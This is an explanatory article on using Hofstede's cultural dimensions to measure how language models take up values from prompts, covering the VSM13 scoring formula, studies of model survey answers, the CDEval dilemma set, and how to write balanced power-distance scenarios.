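# Measuring how language models take up cultural values from prompts, using Hofstede's dimensions

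## What are Hofstede's dimensions, and what does it mean for a prompt to pass on values?

Hofstede's cultural dimensions are six scales for comparing countries' prevailing values. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) developed the first four from a survey of IBM employees and published them in 1980. The two most relevant here are power distance, which concerns attitudes to hierarchy, and individualism. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied the scales to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some measure the values a model shows when it has no information about the user, while others test whether a hint of a culture's values in the user's message changes the model's choices or advice.

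Suppose an employee thinks a manager's plan contains a mistake and asks a model whether to say so at the next meeting. In one version, the message contains nothing else. In a second version, the employee also describes the office: staff address directors by title, nobody speaks in a meeting until a senior person invites them to, and juniors carry out decisions without comment. The employee never asks the model to respect these customs. If the model recommends speaking up in reply to the first message and staying silent in reply to the second, has it taken up the office's values?

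A model that advises staying quiet may have taken up the prompt's values, but it may also be responding to facts in the description of the office. Someone who contradicts a director there may well suffer for it, and an adviser who dislikes hierarchy would still point that out. "Stay quiet, because they will punish you" and "stay quiet, because the decision is the director's to make" recommend the same thing, but only the second accepts the hierarchy as legitimate. Tone can also mislead. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use one language model to rate the written answers of others. For power distance, they instruct it to ignore politeness and a deferential manner and to rate only the position an answer takes on authority and status.

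### Where the dimensions came from

Hofstede joined IBM in 1965 and set up a personnel research department. The team interviewed employees and wrote about 150 questions on everyday matters such as pay, job security and relations with one's boss, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 1967 and 1973, employees in more than 70 national subsidiaries filled in about 117,000 questionnaires. According to the Geert Hofstede online exhibition, the clearest patterns appeared when Hofstede averaged the answers by country. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but either group's answers put the countries in the same order.

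He then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Because he used country averages, each group consists of questions that separate the same countries. One group included how important it was to have a superior one can respect and how important it was to be consulted by that superior, which count in opposite directions. This group became power distance, a term Hofstede took from the Dutch scholar Mauk Mulder. Some groupings look odd at first, such as the inclusion of employees' ratings of their own health in uncertainty avoidance, where good health lowers the score.

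The IBM data yielded four dimensions. Hofstede added a fifth, long-term orientation, after working in the 1980s with Michael Harris Bond, a psychologist who had been doing research in China. Michael Minkov identified a sixth, indulgence, in data from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values, and Hofstede adopted it in 2010.

### The six dimensions

Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. It concerns what subordinates, pupils and children put up with or think proper, more than how much power bosses actually hold. Each dimension has two ends, or poles. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, similar to the one above, someone at the low pole who disagrees with a team leader defends their own view, while someone at the high pole defers to the leader's experience and judgment. An eCampusOntario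 textbook describes workplaces at the low pole as having flat structures and consultation, and those at the high pole as having tall hierarchies in which subordinates expect instructions. The same difference appears in families, for example in whether a teenager may argue with a grandparent's decision.

Individualism measures how far people put personal goals and loose ties before loyalty to a group. Hofstede, in a note for the journal *AIB Insights*, describes an individualist society as one that expects people to look after themselves and their immediate family. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to close-knit groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty. A graduate with an attractive job offer abroad would take it in an individualist society if it suited their own plans, while in a collectivist society the needs of parents and relatives would weigh more and might settle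 the matter. Individualism and collectivism have little to do with being selfish or warm. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* compares people in individualist societies to atoms flying around in a gas, and people in collectivist societies to atoms fixed in a crystal.

The other four need less explanation. The examples in the table paraphrase questions from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas built to test language models.

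| Dimension | What it concerns | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unease in unclear or unknown situations | Leave travel plans open to change | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Masculinity | Competition and material success against care and quality of life | Value relationships and free time | Value career standing and earnings |
| Long-term orientation | Preparing for the future against honouring the past and present | Prefer immediate perks and recognition at work | Prefer lasting job satisfaction |
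| Indulgence | Freedom to enjoy life against restraint by social norms | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its own sake |

Two of the names are easy to misread. Uncertainty avoidance is about anxiety over the unknown, and Hofstede insisted that it differs from avoiding risk. Masculinity got its name because it was the only dimension on which men consistently scored higher than women. The IBM questions behind it covered topics such as salary, prestige and trust, and none were about gender roles. Some recent researchers, including Dierking and colleagues, call it "motivation toward achievement and success". "High" and "low" only label the two ends of a dimension and don't imply praise or blame.

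### What a score describes

Hofstede placed countries on scales that run roughly from 0 to 100. Austria scores 11 on power distance, the United States 40 and Guatemala 95. These scores only show where countries stand relative to each other, based on answers from comparable people in each. A score of 40 does not mean that 40 percent of Americans accept hierarchy, or that an American accepts 40 percent of it.

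It matters a great deal that the respondents are comparable. Hofstede's IBM respondents did similar jobs for the same company, so nationality was the main difference between the national groups. In the *AIB Insights* note, he disagreed with two researchers, Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who had given a version of his questionnaire to students from seven Arab societies and were surprised that their scores differed from his. Hofstede replied that he would have been surprised if the scores had matched, since the students were in Sharjah in 2006 and the earlier respondents had worked for IBM around 1970. Such studies do usually reproduce the differences between countries.

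The scores also don't describe individuals. Hofstede, who had trained as a psychologist, first tried to analyse the IBM data person by person. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management* (2011), he recalls struggling for a long time before he found that each country's average answers made much more sense. A person from Guatemala may detest hierarchy even though the country scores 95 on power distance.

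Hofstede thought organisations needed dimensions of their own, which further complicates the example of the strict office. When he and his colleagues compared 20 units of Danish and Dutch organisations, they found only small differences in values but larger ones in daily practices. These practices fell into six dimensions, such as tight versus loose control, that were quite different from those for national cultures. By his standards, then, never interrupting the director is an office practice, and it doesn't show whether the staff hold the values of a high power distance society.

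Researchers who test language models borrow the dimensions more loosely. They write situations in which one action fits the high pole and another fits the low pole, and record which one the model picks or argues for. Dierking and colleagues are careful about what this yields: a record of choices on a fixed family of contrasts, which amounts to neither a psychological profile nor a national culture score. "The model took up high power distance values" is shorthand for a change in such choices. (Whether the dimensions mean the same thing for a model as for people is a dispute of its own.)

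### What the model receives and how it answers

A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens. Based on the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. In a chatbot, that usually includes a system prompt, which the developer or operator writes and the user rarely sees, along with any earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. Any of these parts can contain a hint about culture.

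The same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and asked most of their models each version of a question five times. For the employee's dilemma, a single pair of replies would therefore prove little, but there would be a difference worth explaining if 17 of 20 replies to the bare message recommended speaking up and only 9 of 20 replies to the message about the strict office did.

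A model's default is the answer it tends to give when the prompt contains no cultural hint. On power distance, the default is often low. Wang and colleagues tested several models in late 2023 and found that GPT-4 favoured the high power distance option about 24 percent of the time on average, and about 19 percent in questions about work. The Chinese model Baichuan2-13B-Chat favoured it 54 percent of the time. Those models are old now, but *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports average scores on the negative side of the power distance scale for the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models it covers, in both English and Chinese. Qwen's scores were too close to zero to show much of a leaning. A model with a low default will probably tell the employee to raise the mistake, tactfully, even if the prompt includes nothing about the office.

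### Default, knowledge, instruction and cue

Knowing a model's default viewpoint tells us little about how far the model can move from it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. They use the term "steerability" for the ability to adopt a viewpoint on explicit instruction, and their experiments separate it from the default. When they trained models to favour one pole of a dimension, the models soon chose that pole by default on nearly all new questions, but also became worse at following instructions to answer from the opposite pole. Further training, solely on recognising which answer fits which pole, restored much of that ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

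Knowing about a culture is different from taking on its values. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The model had the fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it out.

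Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar gap with hints inside a conversation. A user might mention buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, or give a phone number in the French format. Models could usually infer the country from such details, but often failed to use its customary units of measurement. The prompt asked for an answer suited to the user, so the task mixes reacting to a hint with following an instruction. Units also have a correct answer in each country, unlike the question of whether to contradict a manager, so success with facts of this kind is weak evidence about values. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of whether models adapt facts such as tax dates and mains voltage to the user's location, treats alignment with cultural values as a distinct capability for much the same reason.

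In the employee's case, a model may lean towards advising them to speak up by default, accurately describe how staff behave in a rigid hierarchy, and argue convincingly for deference when told to, yet give the same advice whether or not the employee describes the office. Such a model can describe the culture and follow instructions, but it does not respond to the cue.

To isolate that response, researchers put the same question to a model under different conditions. In the neutral condition, the message comes with no cultural hint or instruction. It can still include a system prompt, and Dierking and colleagues use one that tells the model not to assume any nationality or personal biography. An implicit cue suggests a culture or a value without naming it or asking the model to follow it, like the customs of the strict office. An explicit instruction asks the model to answer from a named culture's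 viewpoint or according to a described value, for example "advise me as someone who believes that juniors should defer to their superiors".

A statement such as "I am from India" fits neither description well, since it names a country but contains no request. Miao et al. and Veselovsky et al. both count such statements as explicit. The term "country label" distinguishes them from real instructions, which matters when comparing results across studies.

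If the advice changes between the neutral condition and the implicit cue, fear of the director's anger could still be the reason. One way to test this is to describe the office and then ask about something outside it, such as how a neighbourhood association should choose its chair. The director has no power there, so prudence would be a less likely explanation for a more deferential answer. If the advice does not change, the explicit instruction helps to interpret the result. If the model recommends deference under the instruction but not after the description of the office, its answer to this question can change, but the description did not change it. If the model recommends speaking up even under the instruction, the result is much less informative, because the answer may stay the same whatever the prompt contains.

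## What does Hofstede's questionnaire show when a model answers it?

The most direct way to test a model's values is to give it the survey that Hofstede wrote for people. The current version, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM13), has 24 questions on work, private life and society, followed by six on details about the respondent, such as age, job and nationality. Each of the 24 has five numbered answers. The score for each dimension is calculated from a group's average answers to four of these questions.

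### How four averages become a score

The table shortens the four power distance questions from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

| Question | Topic | Answer 1 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | In an ideal job, having a boss you can respect | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance |
| 7 | In an ideal job, having your boss consult you on decisions about your work | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance |
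| 20 | How often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher | Never | Always |
| 23 | Organisations should avoid, at all cost, giving some subordinates two bosses | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

The formula takes two differences between averages, weights them and adds a constant:

Power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the group's average answer to question 7, and likewise for the others. A low number means "important", so a group that cares little about being consulted has a high m07, which raises the score. A group that badly wants a boss it can respect has a low m02, which also raises the score. Frequent fear of contradicting the boss and a strong dislike of having two bosses raise it too.

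Suppose a group's averages are 3.0 for question 7, 2.0 for question 2, 3.2 for question 20 and 2.6 for question 23. The difference between questions 7 and 2 is 1.0, which gives 35 points. The difference between questions 20 and 23 is 0.6, which gives 15, so the score is 50 + C. If ten people in a group of 50 each answer question 7 one step higher, the average for that question rises by 0.2 and the score rises by 7 points.

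The constant C is the same for every group in a study, so it cancels out when a researcher compares two of those groups. It can decide the result when the researcher compares a group with a published country score. In the example, the same answers give a score of 40 if C is −10, which matches the United States, and 95 if C is 45, which matches Guatemala. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing C either to bring the scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old data.

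To set C properly, a researcher would survey comparable people in a country that already has a score and see how far the results differ from that score. It is hard to say which people would be comparable to a language model.

### The first attempts

In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) put the questions to ChatGPT soon after its release. To avoid treating it as a person with a job, they changed "you" to an average member of one of five nations, as in "For an average American, having a boss (direct superior) you can respect is...". They scored ChatGPT's answers for Americans as 2.5 on question 7 and 2 on the other three, which comes to 17.5 + C. All four answers began by referring to surveys. They described what Americans think and don't show whether ChatGPT itself leaned the same way.

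The scores also changed sharply with the wording of the prompt. For China, power distance was 37.5 with the opening "For an average Chinese" and −37.5 with "In the China culture setting", both in English. Cao and colleagues set C to zero and then checked whether ChatGPT ranked the six dimensions in the same order as the human scores for each country. The correlation was highest for the United States, at 0.70, but with only six dimensions to rank, none of the correlations for a single prompt was statistically significant. Setting C to zero can also change which dimension ranks highest, because each dimension has its own C.

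In a small side experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person. Its first answer scored 1.5, close to "of utmost importance". The score went to 2.5 when they told it that it was wrong and that Chinese people care more about other things, and to 3.5 when they mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work hardly mattered. It fell to 1.0 when they insisted that everyone in China finds such work supremely important, so these scores don't measure a settled value.

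In work published at a conference in January 2025, Masoud and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, averaging five runs per question. They lacked the constants needed to compare the models' scores with Hofstede's, so they compared rankings instead. They checked whether a model answering as an American, as a Chinese person and as someone from an Arab country put the three in the same order as Hofstede's scores on each dimension. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Averaged over the dimensions, GPT-4 scored 0.11, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73.

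Three countries make only three pairs, however, so without ties, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers tau from 1 to 0.33. Random guessing would get the whole order right one time in six. The printed formula for masculinity also has a weight of 25 where the other studies have 35, which could affect some rankings if the calculation used it. The results are now out of date, and they were weak evidence even about the models of 2023.

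### Eight models, six countries

Two studies from December 2025 are much larger. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) treats each combination of a model and a prompt as a "population" that answers the survey 50 times, the number Hofstede recommends. In the neutral condition, the system prompt reads "You are an average person answering a survey question." In the other six, the average person is from the United States, France, Japan, Iran, India or China. Because these prompts name the country explicitly and the study includes no implicit cues, it measures defaults and steerability.

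The eight models yield 56 populations. To compare a population with a country, Luther and Brown add up the absolute differences in score on the six dimensions. They call a total of up to 90 points (an average of 15 per dimension) strong alignment, and a total between 90 and 120 soft alignment.

In the neutral condition, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 came within 52 points of it and GPT-5 within 87, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had soft alignments with it. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. A model's country of origin did not predict which country it was closest to. Both Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were further from China than from any other country, and the French model, Mistral Large, was furthest from France.

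The next step was to see whether naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's scores. The table gives each model's total distance from the six countries' scores, first for its neutral answers and then for its answers when the instruction named the country being compared.

| Model | Neutral total | Total with instruction | Change as reported | Change relative to neutral total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
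| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −32.5% | −24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −30.9% | −23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −16.7% | −14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −15.7% | −13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −12.8% | −11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −6.3% | −5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −3.7% | −3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | +27.3% | +37.6% |

The last two columns differ because the paper calculates its reported percentages by dividing each change by the total after the instruction instead of the total before it. This mistake makes the improvements look larger and Llama's deterioration look smaller. The paper's percentages by country use the correct base. Total distance fell by 22.3 percent for India, 19.1 percent for Japan, 17.2 percent for China and 13.2 percent for the United States, but rose by 3.5 percent for Iran and 13.6 percent for France.

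Across all models and countries, the instruction removed about a tenth of the total distance. The remaining distance averaged about 152 points per comparison, or 25 per dimension. Some models moved away from the country they were already close to. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 52 points from the United States by default and 98 when told to be American.

### Where the instructions went wrong

Differences between a model's scores under two instructions are more informative than distances, because C cancels out. The next table shows how much higher each model scored on power distance when answering as a French, Japanese or Chinese person than as an American. The first row gives the same differences for the country scores in Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015).

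| | France minus US | Japan minus US | China minus US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | +28 | +14 | +40 |
| GPT-5 | +47 | +74 | +78 |
| GPT-4.1 | −16 | +55 | +68 |
| Llama 3.1 | +13 | +60 | +60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −20 | +22 | +25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1 | +22 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −49 | +19 | −9 |
| Mistral Large | −2 | −2 | +9 |
| GPT-4 | −26 | −3 | 0 |

GPT-5 clearly responds to the instruction, but it exaggerates the difference between countries. It scores 74 points higher when answering as a Japanese person than as an American, while the published scores are 14 points apart. Luther and Brown also judge that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 moved too far. GPT-4's scores hardly differ between the Chinese and American respondents, yet it has the lowest total distance of any model in the study. A low total can simply mean that a model's scores stay near the middle of every scale.

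Luther and Brown report that the models' power distance scores matched the real surveys well, with democracies scoring lower than non-democracies. France was an exception for six of the eight models, which scored it below the United States even though its published score is well above. They seem to have answered from a general picture of Western democracies, in which the French are at least as egalitarian as the Americans. Under the French instruction, every model's six scores were closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average.

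### Two languages, two countries

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, use the same method but cover only the United States and China, and ask the questions in both English and Simplified Chinese. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models, with 20 runs per condition, which is Hofstede's minimum.

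When asked in English with no country named, four of the six models aligned strongly with the United States. Instructing the models in English to be Chinese cut their total distance to China by 29.8 percent. Asking in Chinese with no country named had less effect, cutting it by 15.2 percent, and adding the instruction in Chinese cut the remaining distance by another 7.5 percent. Instructing the models in English to be American made their match with the United States 4.2 percent worse, since most had little room to improve. A later study compares the effects of language and instruction on a larger scale, using 63 survey items in 11 languages.

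The only strong alignment with China came from GPT-4.1 when it was asked in Chinese and the prompt named no country. Its distance was 89.25, just under the limit of 90.

That result depends on the constants C. Both studies set these constants so that the midpoint between the models' highest and lowest scores on each dimension is 50. The constants therefore depend on which models and prompts are in the study, and adding one extreme model could change every other model's distance to China. The two studies' constants differ by 12.5 points on long-term orientation and by 25.6 points over the six dimensions. With the constants from the six-country study, GPT-4.1's distance to China would be about 101, and the strong alignment would become a soft one.

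DeepSeek-V3.1 is a similar case. In English, with the same neutral system prompt, its distance to the United States is 52 in one study and 76 in the other. Rescoring the first study's answers with the second study's constants gives about 77, so the different constants can account for nearly all of the gap.

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 may have come out close to Iran just because they gave middling answers. Iran's published scores are between 40 and 59 on every dimension except long-term orientation. A population that scored exactly 50 on every dimension would be about 79 points from Iran, which counts as a strong alignment. The country scores can also change. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, the consultancy last updated its figures for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023.

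### Fifty runs and fifty people

When 50 people answer a survey, their answers reflect different upbringings, jobs and temperaments, and we can learn something about their society from the average. Fifty runs of a model differ only because tokens are chosen at random from the same set of probabilities. Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they might among people. But the amount of variation then depends on that setting, and nothing suggests that it resembles the disagreements among 50 Japanese employees.

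Llama 3.1's 50 runs seem to have given almost identical answers, even at the maximum temperature. If all 50 runs give the same answer to each question, the averages are whole numbers, and the score minus C can only take certain values, such as 25, 35 or 50 for power distance. Of Llama's 42 scores, 38 have exactly values of this kind. Three of the other four are off by the amount that one run with a different answer would cause.

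A one-step change in the answer to a single question can move the power distance score by 25 or 35 points, because those are the weights in the formula. Llama scored 66.6 in the neutral condition, 41.6 as an American and 101.6 as a Japanese or Chinese person, which are exactly 25 points below and 35 points above its neutral score. Across all the models, the average answers to 10 of the 24 questions barely changed between populations, so one or two questions accounted for most of the change in each dimension.

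More runs give a more precise estimate of how a model answers a given wording under given settings. They don't show whether it would answer the same way if the options came in a different order or the question had another format. Even in a survey of people, 50 respondents is a small sample. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of one point and are independent of each other, the standard error of a power distance score is about 9 points with 50 respondents and 14 with 20. Luther and Brown acknowledge that most of Hofstede's populations numbered in the hundreds.

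The last six questions of the VSM13 check that the groups are comparable, as Hofstede required. Masoud and colleagues had to answer them for the models. They gave the gender as "nongender" and the age as not applicable, assumed that all models had a similar education and occupation, and gave the nationality as American when the questions were in English. Better answers are hard to think of, which suggests that the questions don't apply to models.

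### An ideal job and an actual decision

The survey also works poorly when people answer it. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) gave three of its scales to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Their country scores for power distance correlated at only 0.17 with the published ones, and answers to the four power distance questions did not vary together as measures of one thing should. The question about having two bosses correlated most strongly with the published scores.

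None of the four questions is about what the respondent would do. Two are about preferences for an ideal job, though a model will never have a job, and another is about the respondent's opinion of organisation charts. Question 20 is about how often subordinates are afraid, and a model that answers "usually" for Japan may only be repeating descriptions of Japanese offices in its training data. That answer raises its power distance score, but the same model could still tell a Japanese employee to speak up. Rewording the questions to be about "the average person", as Luther and Brown did for many of them, makes this problem worse because it turns questions about the respondent's values into questions about other people.

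The models also had to reply with a number and give no reasons. In the example of the employee who has spotted a mistake in the manager's plan, the reasons showed whether the employee kept silent out of prudence or because they accepted the hierarchy.

Scenarios are closer to what people ask chatbots. The model has to choose between pointing out a mistake and keeping quiet, or advise someone who faces that choice, instead of rating how important it is to be consulted. Researchers can write hundreds of such scenarios for each dimension, so no single question accounts for a quarter of the score. Writing new scenarios also reduces the risk that the model was trained on the test, which Cao and colleagues could not rule out for Hofstede's survey.

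For studying implicit cues, the main advantage of a scenario is that it can include them naturally. A name, a place or a description of how the office runs fits into a story about a meeting, but would look odd in front of "How important is moderation?". The share of scenarios in which a model defers to the boss can't be compared with Guatemala's score of 95 because it isn't on Hofstede's scale, but it was never clear that the models' VSM13 scores were on that scale either.

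## How is a cultural dimension turned into a scenario and a score?

Psychologists measured cultural values with scenarios long before anyone tried it on language models. Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, used scenarios to separate kinds of individualism and collectivism by how people view hierarchy. In "horizontal" patterns people see each other as equals, and in "vertical" ones they accept differences in rank. A vertical collectivist gives up personal goals for the group and submits to its authorities, while a horizontal collectivist shares goals with others but does not submit easily.

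Triandis and Gelfand asked people to describe situations from student life and edited these into 50 scenarios. Graduate students who knew the definitions of the four types then wrote one answer for each. In one scenario, a student buying clothes chooses whether it matters most that the style suits their unique personality (horizontal individualism), impresses people (vertical individualism), is worn by their friends (horizontal collectivism) or is recommended by their parents (vertical collectivism). Eight other graduate students matched each answer to a type. A scenario was kept only if seven of the eight agreed, which left 36.

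A respondent's score for a type was the number of times they chose the answer representing that type. The 127 respondents, all Illinois undergraduates, also rated attitude statements such as "Winning is everything". Although the scenarios had passed a strict check, the scores agreed only modestly with these ratings. The correlations were 0.51 for vertical individualism, 0.41 for horizontal collectivism, 0.29 for vertical collectivism and 0.11 for horizontal individualism. Triandis and Gelfand suspect that the last figure is so low because nearly all American students are horizontal individualists, which leaves little variation to correlate.

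The format also affects the scores, because choosing one answer means rejecting the others, so a high score for one type lowers the rest. Horizontal and vertical individualism correlated at −0.50 in the scenarios but at +0.30 in the attitude statements. The effect is strongest when there are only two options, as in most tests for language models, because every choice of the high pole rejects the low one. A model that would rate both actions very highly can get the same score as one that would give both the lowest rating.

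### How CDEval works

Wang and colleagues designed the 2,953 dilemmas in *CDEval* to cross Hofstede's six dimensions with seven domains: family, education, work, wellness, lifestyle, arts, and science. They gave GPT-4 a dimension, a short definition and a topic, and asked for five questions at a time, each with one answer option for each pole of the dimension. They then added randomly chosen questions from this first batch to new prompts as examples, for more variety.

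Research students from Wang and colleagues' own group checked the results by hand. They checked that the question and options reflected the intended dimension, that the two options expressed clearly different orientations, and that the domain suited the dimension. They also corrected the language and removed redundant text. Wang and colleagues set no threshold like the seven-out-of-eight rule and don't report how often the checkers agreed. The final set has 512 questions for power distance.

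Each question goes to the model in three styles. The "A/B" style asks which option the model would choose and tells it to reply with a letter. "Repeat" tells it to copy out the option it prefers, and "compare" asks whether it prefers one option over the other, yes or no. Each style comes in both option orders, which makes six prompts per question. For each prompt, the first equation gives the share of runs in which the model chose the target pole:

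P(g | sₜ) = (1/R) Σₖ 1[aₜₖ = g]

Here g is the target pole (high power distance, for example), sₜ is one of the six prompts, R is the number of runs and aₜₖ is the model's choice in run k. The bracket is 1 if the choice matches the target pole and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with no clear preference makes the share 0.5. GPT-4 had one run per prompt instead of the usual five, so each of its question scores comes from six answers.

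The second equation combines the six prompts into one score for the question:

P(g | S) = Σₜ wₜ P(g | sₜ)

S is the set of six prompts, and wₜ is the weight of each prompt. A model's score on a dimension is its average score across all the questions for that dimension.

Some models tended to answer "yes" in the compare style whichever option came first, so Wang and colleagues gave less weight to styles in which reversing the options often changed the choice. A style's weight is proportional to exp(−U/1000), where U is the number of such changes, and is split equally between the two orders. For GPT-4, the weights were 0.714 for the A/B style, 0.147 for repeat and 0.139 for compare.

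Suppose GPT-4 is asked about disagreeing with a team leader, and it defers on both A/B prompts, one of the two repeat prompts and neither compare prompt. It has deferred in three of six answers, but its score is 0.714 + 0.147/2, or about 0.79.

The weights also differ a great deal between models. Qwen's scores come almost entirely from the A/B style (0.999), while Baichuan-13B's come almost entirely from the repeat style (0.995), so any difference between their scores partly reflects how the questions were asked. If the calculation followed the printed formula, GPT-4's weights imply that reversing the options changed its choice on about 1,580 more questions (over half the dataset) in the repeat style than in the A/B style.

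### The first results

In late 2023, most of the 17 models leaned towards low power distance, low masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. They were mostly near the middle on individualism and uncertainty avoidance. These are averages, and scores differed greatly between domains, as GPT-4's results show.

| Dimension | Lowest domain | Highest domain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Education, 16% | Family, 31% | 24% |
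| Individualism | Work, 44% | Arts, 63% | 56% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Family, 27% | Wellness, 59% | 40% |
| Masculinity | Family, 17% | Wellness, 41% | 32% |
| Long-term orientation | Arts, 63% | Science, 85% | 77% |
| Indulgence | Lifestyle, 56% | Education, 77% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues read the figure for uncertainty avoidance in wellness as a sign that GPT-4 gives cautious advice about health. That seems right, but the scores are hard to interpret. The cautious option in a health question is often sound medical advice, and choosing it doesn't require a general unease about the unknown. GPT-4 also wrote different questions for each domain, so a difference between domains may come from how it wrote the questions.

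The comparison with countries is weaker still. Wang and colleagues divided Hofstede's country scores by 100 and treated the results as shares of answers. They defined similarity as 1/(1 + d), where d is the straight-line distance between a model's six scores and a country's. The reported similarity between GPT-3.5, asked in English, and the United States was 0.78, though the model's published averages give about 0.69. But a model that chose between the two answers to every question at random would score 50 percent on every dimension, and the same formula would make it 0.79 similar to the United States, 0.71 to Germany and 0.65 to China. The United States' middling scores raise its similarity here, as Iran's did in the VSM13 studies.

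These results are out of date, but researchers still use the questions. Dierking and colleagues used the whole set in October 2026 for their training experiments. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 599 of the questions to test whether Qwen2.5-7B can answer for 20 countries. The best of four methods reached an average rank correlation of only 0.27 with Hofstede's scores.

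### Writing a scenario that tests one thing

Dierking and colleagues chose *CDEval* partly because both answers to its questions are meant to be reasonable and each clearly expresses one perspective. These two requirements are hard to meet together, since the easiest way to make an option clear is to name the value behind it. Some of *CDEval*'s examples do this. One question on indulgence is about recreation that promotes "the joy of life and free expression", and the option for restraint is that such activities "lack restraint". A question on long-term orientation contrasts "long-term job satisfaction" with "immediate job perks", which names the dimension and makes one side sound shallow.

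The example below builds a power distance scenario from scratch to show how to avoid such faults. The first draft has most of the common ones.

| | First draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A domineering head chef insists on keeping an outdated dessert. Priya, a junior cook, has a better idea. What should she do? | A head chef has picked one of two new desserts for a restaurant's menu. Both sold equally well in a trial. A junior cook thinks the other one suits the menu better. There is a week left to change it, and the cook's job is safe either way. What should the cook do? |
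| High pole | Obey the chef's authority without question. | Leave the choice of dessert with the chef. |
| Low pole | Speak up respectfully and suggest the new dessert that customers have been asking for, because everyone's ideas deserve to be heard. | Discuss the choice of dessert with the chef. |

In the draft, only one action is defensible because the chef is domineering, the dessert is outdated and the customers want the new one. Even someone who believes firmly in hierarchy might tell Priya to speak up. The choice between an old dessert and a new one also involves uncertainty avoidance. The words "obey", "authority" and "everyone's ideas" reveal the purpose of the test. A model may also prefer the phrase that sounds kinder. The low option has 21 words and includes a reason, while the high option has six words and no reason. The name Priya suggests an Indian setting, so the scenario can't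 serve as a neutral condition.

The repaired version makes the desserts equally new and popular, which removes the business case and the contrast between old and new. The cook's job is safe, so fear of the chef is no longer a good reason to keep quiet. Neither action harms anyone. The chef is responsible for the menu and has made a decision, while the cook has an honest opinion and plenty of time to share it. The two options have eight words each and differ only in the first word.

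A researcher can check that a scenario measures only one dimension by trying to justify each option without mentioning rank. Somebody might leave the choice with the chef because a dessert isn't worth a conversation, or discuss it because talking rarely does any harm. The second reason is a serious problem with chatbots, which may recommend talking things over in almost any situation. One remedy is to add a companion scenario in which the cook has to fill a gap in the menu and can either pick a dessert or ask the chef to pick one. Talking to the chef is now the option at the high pole, so a model that always recommends a conversation will choose the low pole in the first scenario and the high pole in the second.

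Another check is to replace the chef with a cook of the same rank. If the model recommends a discussion just as often, the chef's position made no difference to its answer, and the scenario isn't measuring power distance in that model.

Tidying a scenario in this way gives more control but makes it less realistic. Real dilemmas rarely involve two equally good desserts and a guaranteed job, and a model may identify such a balanced story as a test. This trade-off is one reason to write many scenarios with different imperfections.

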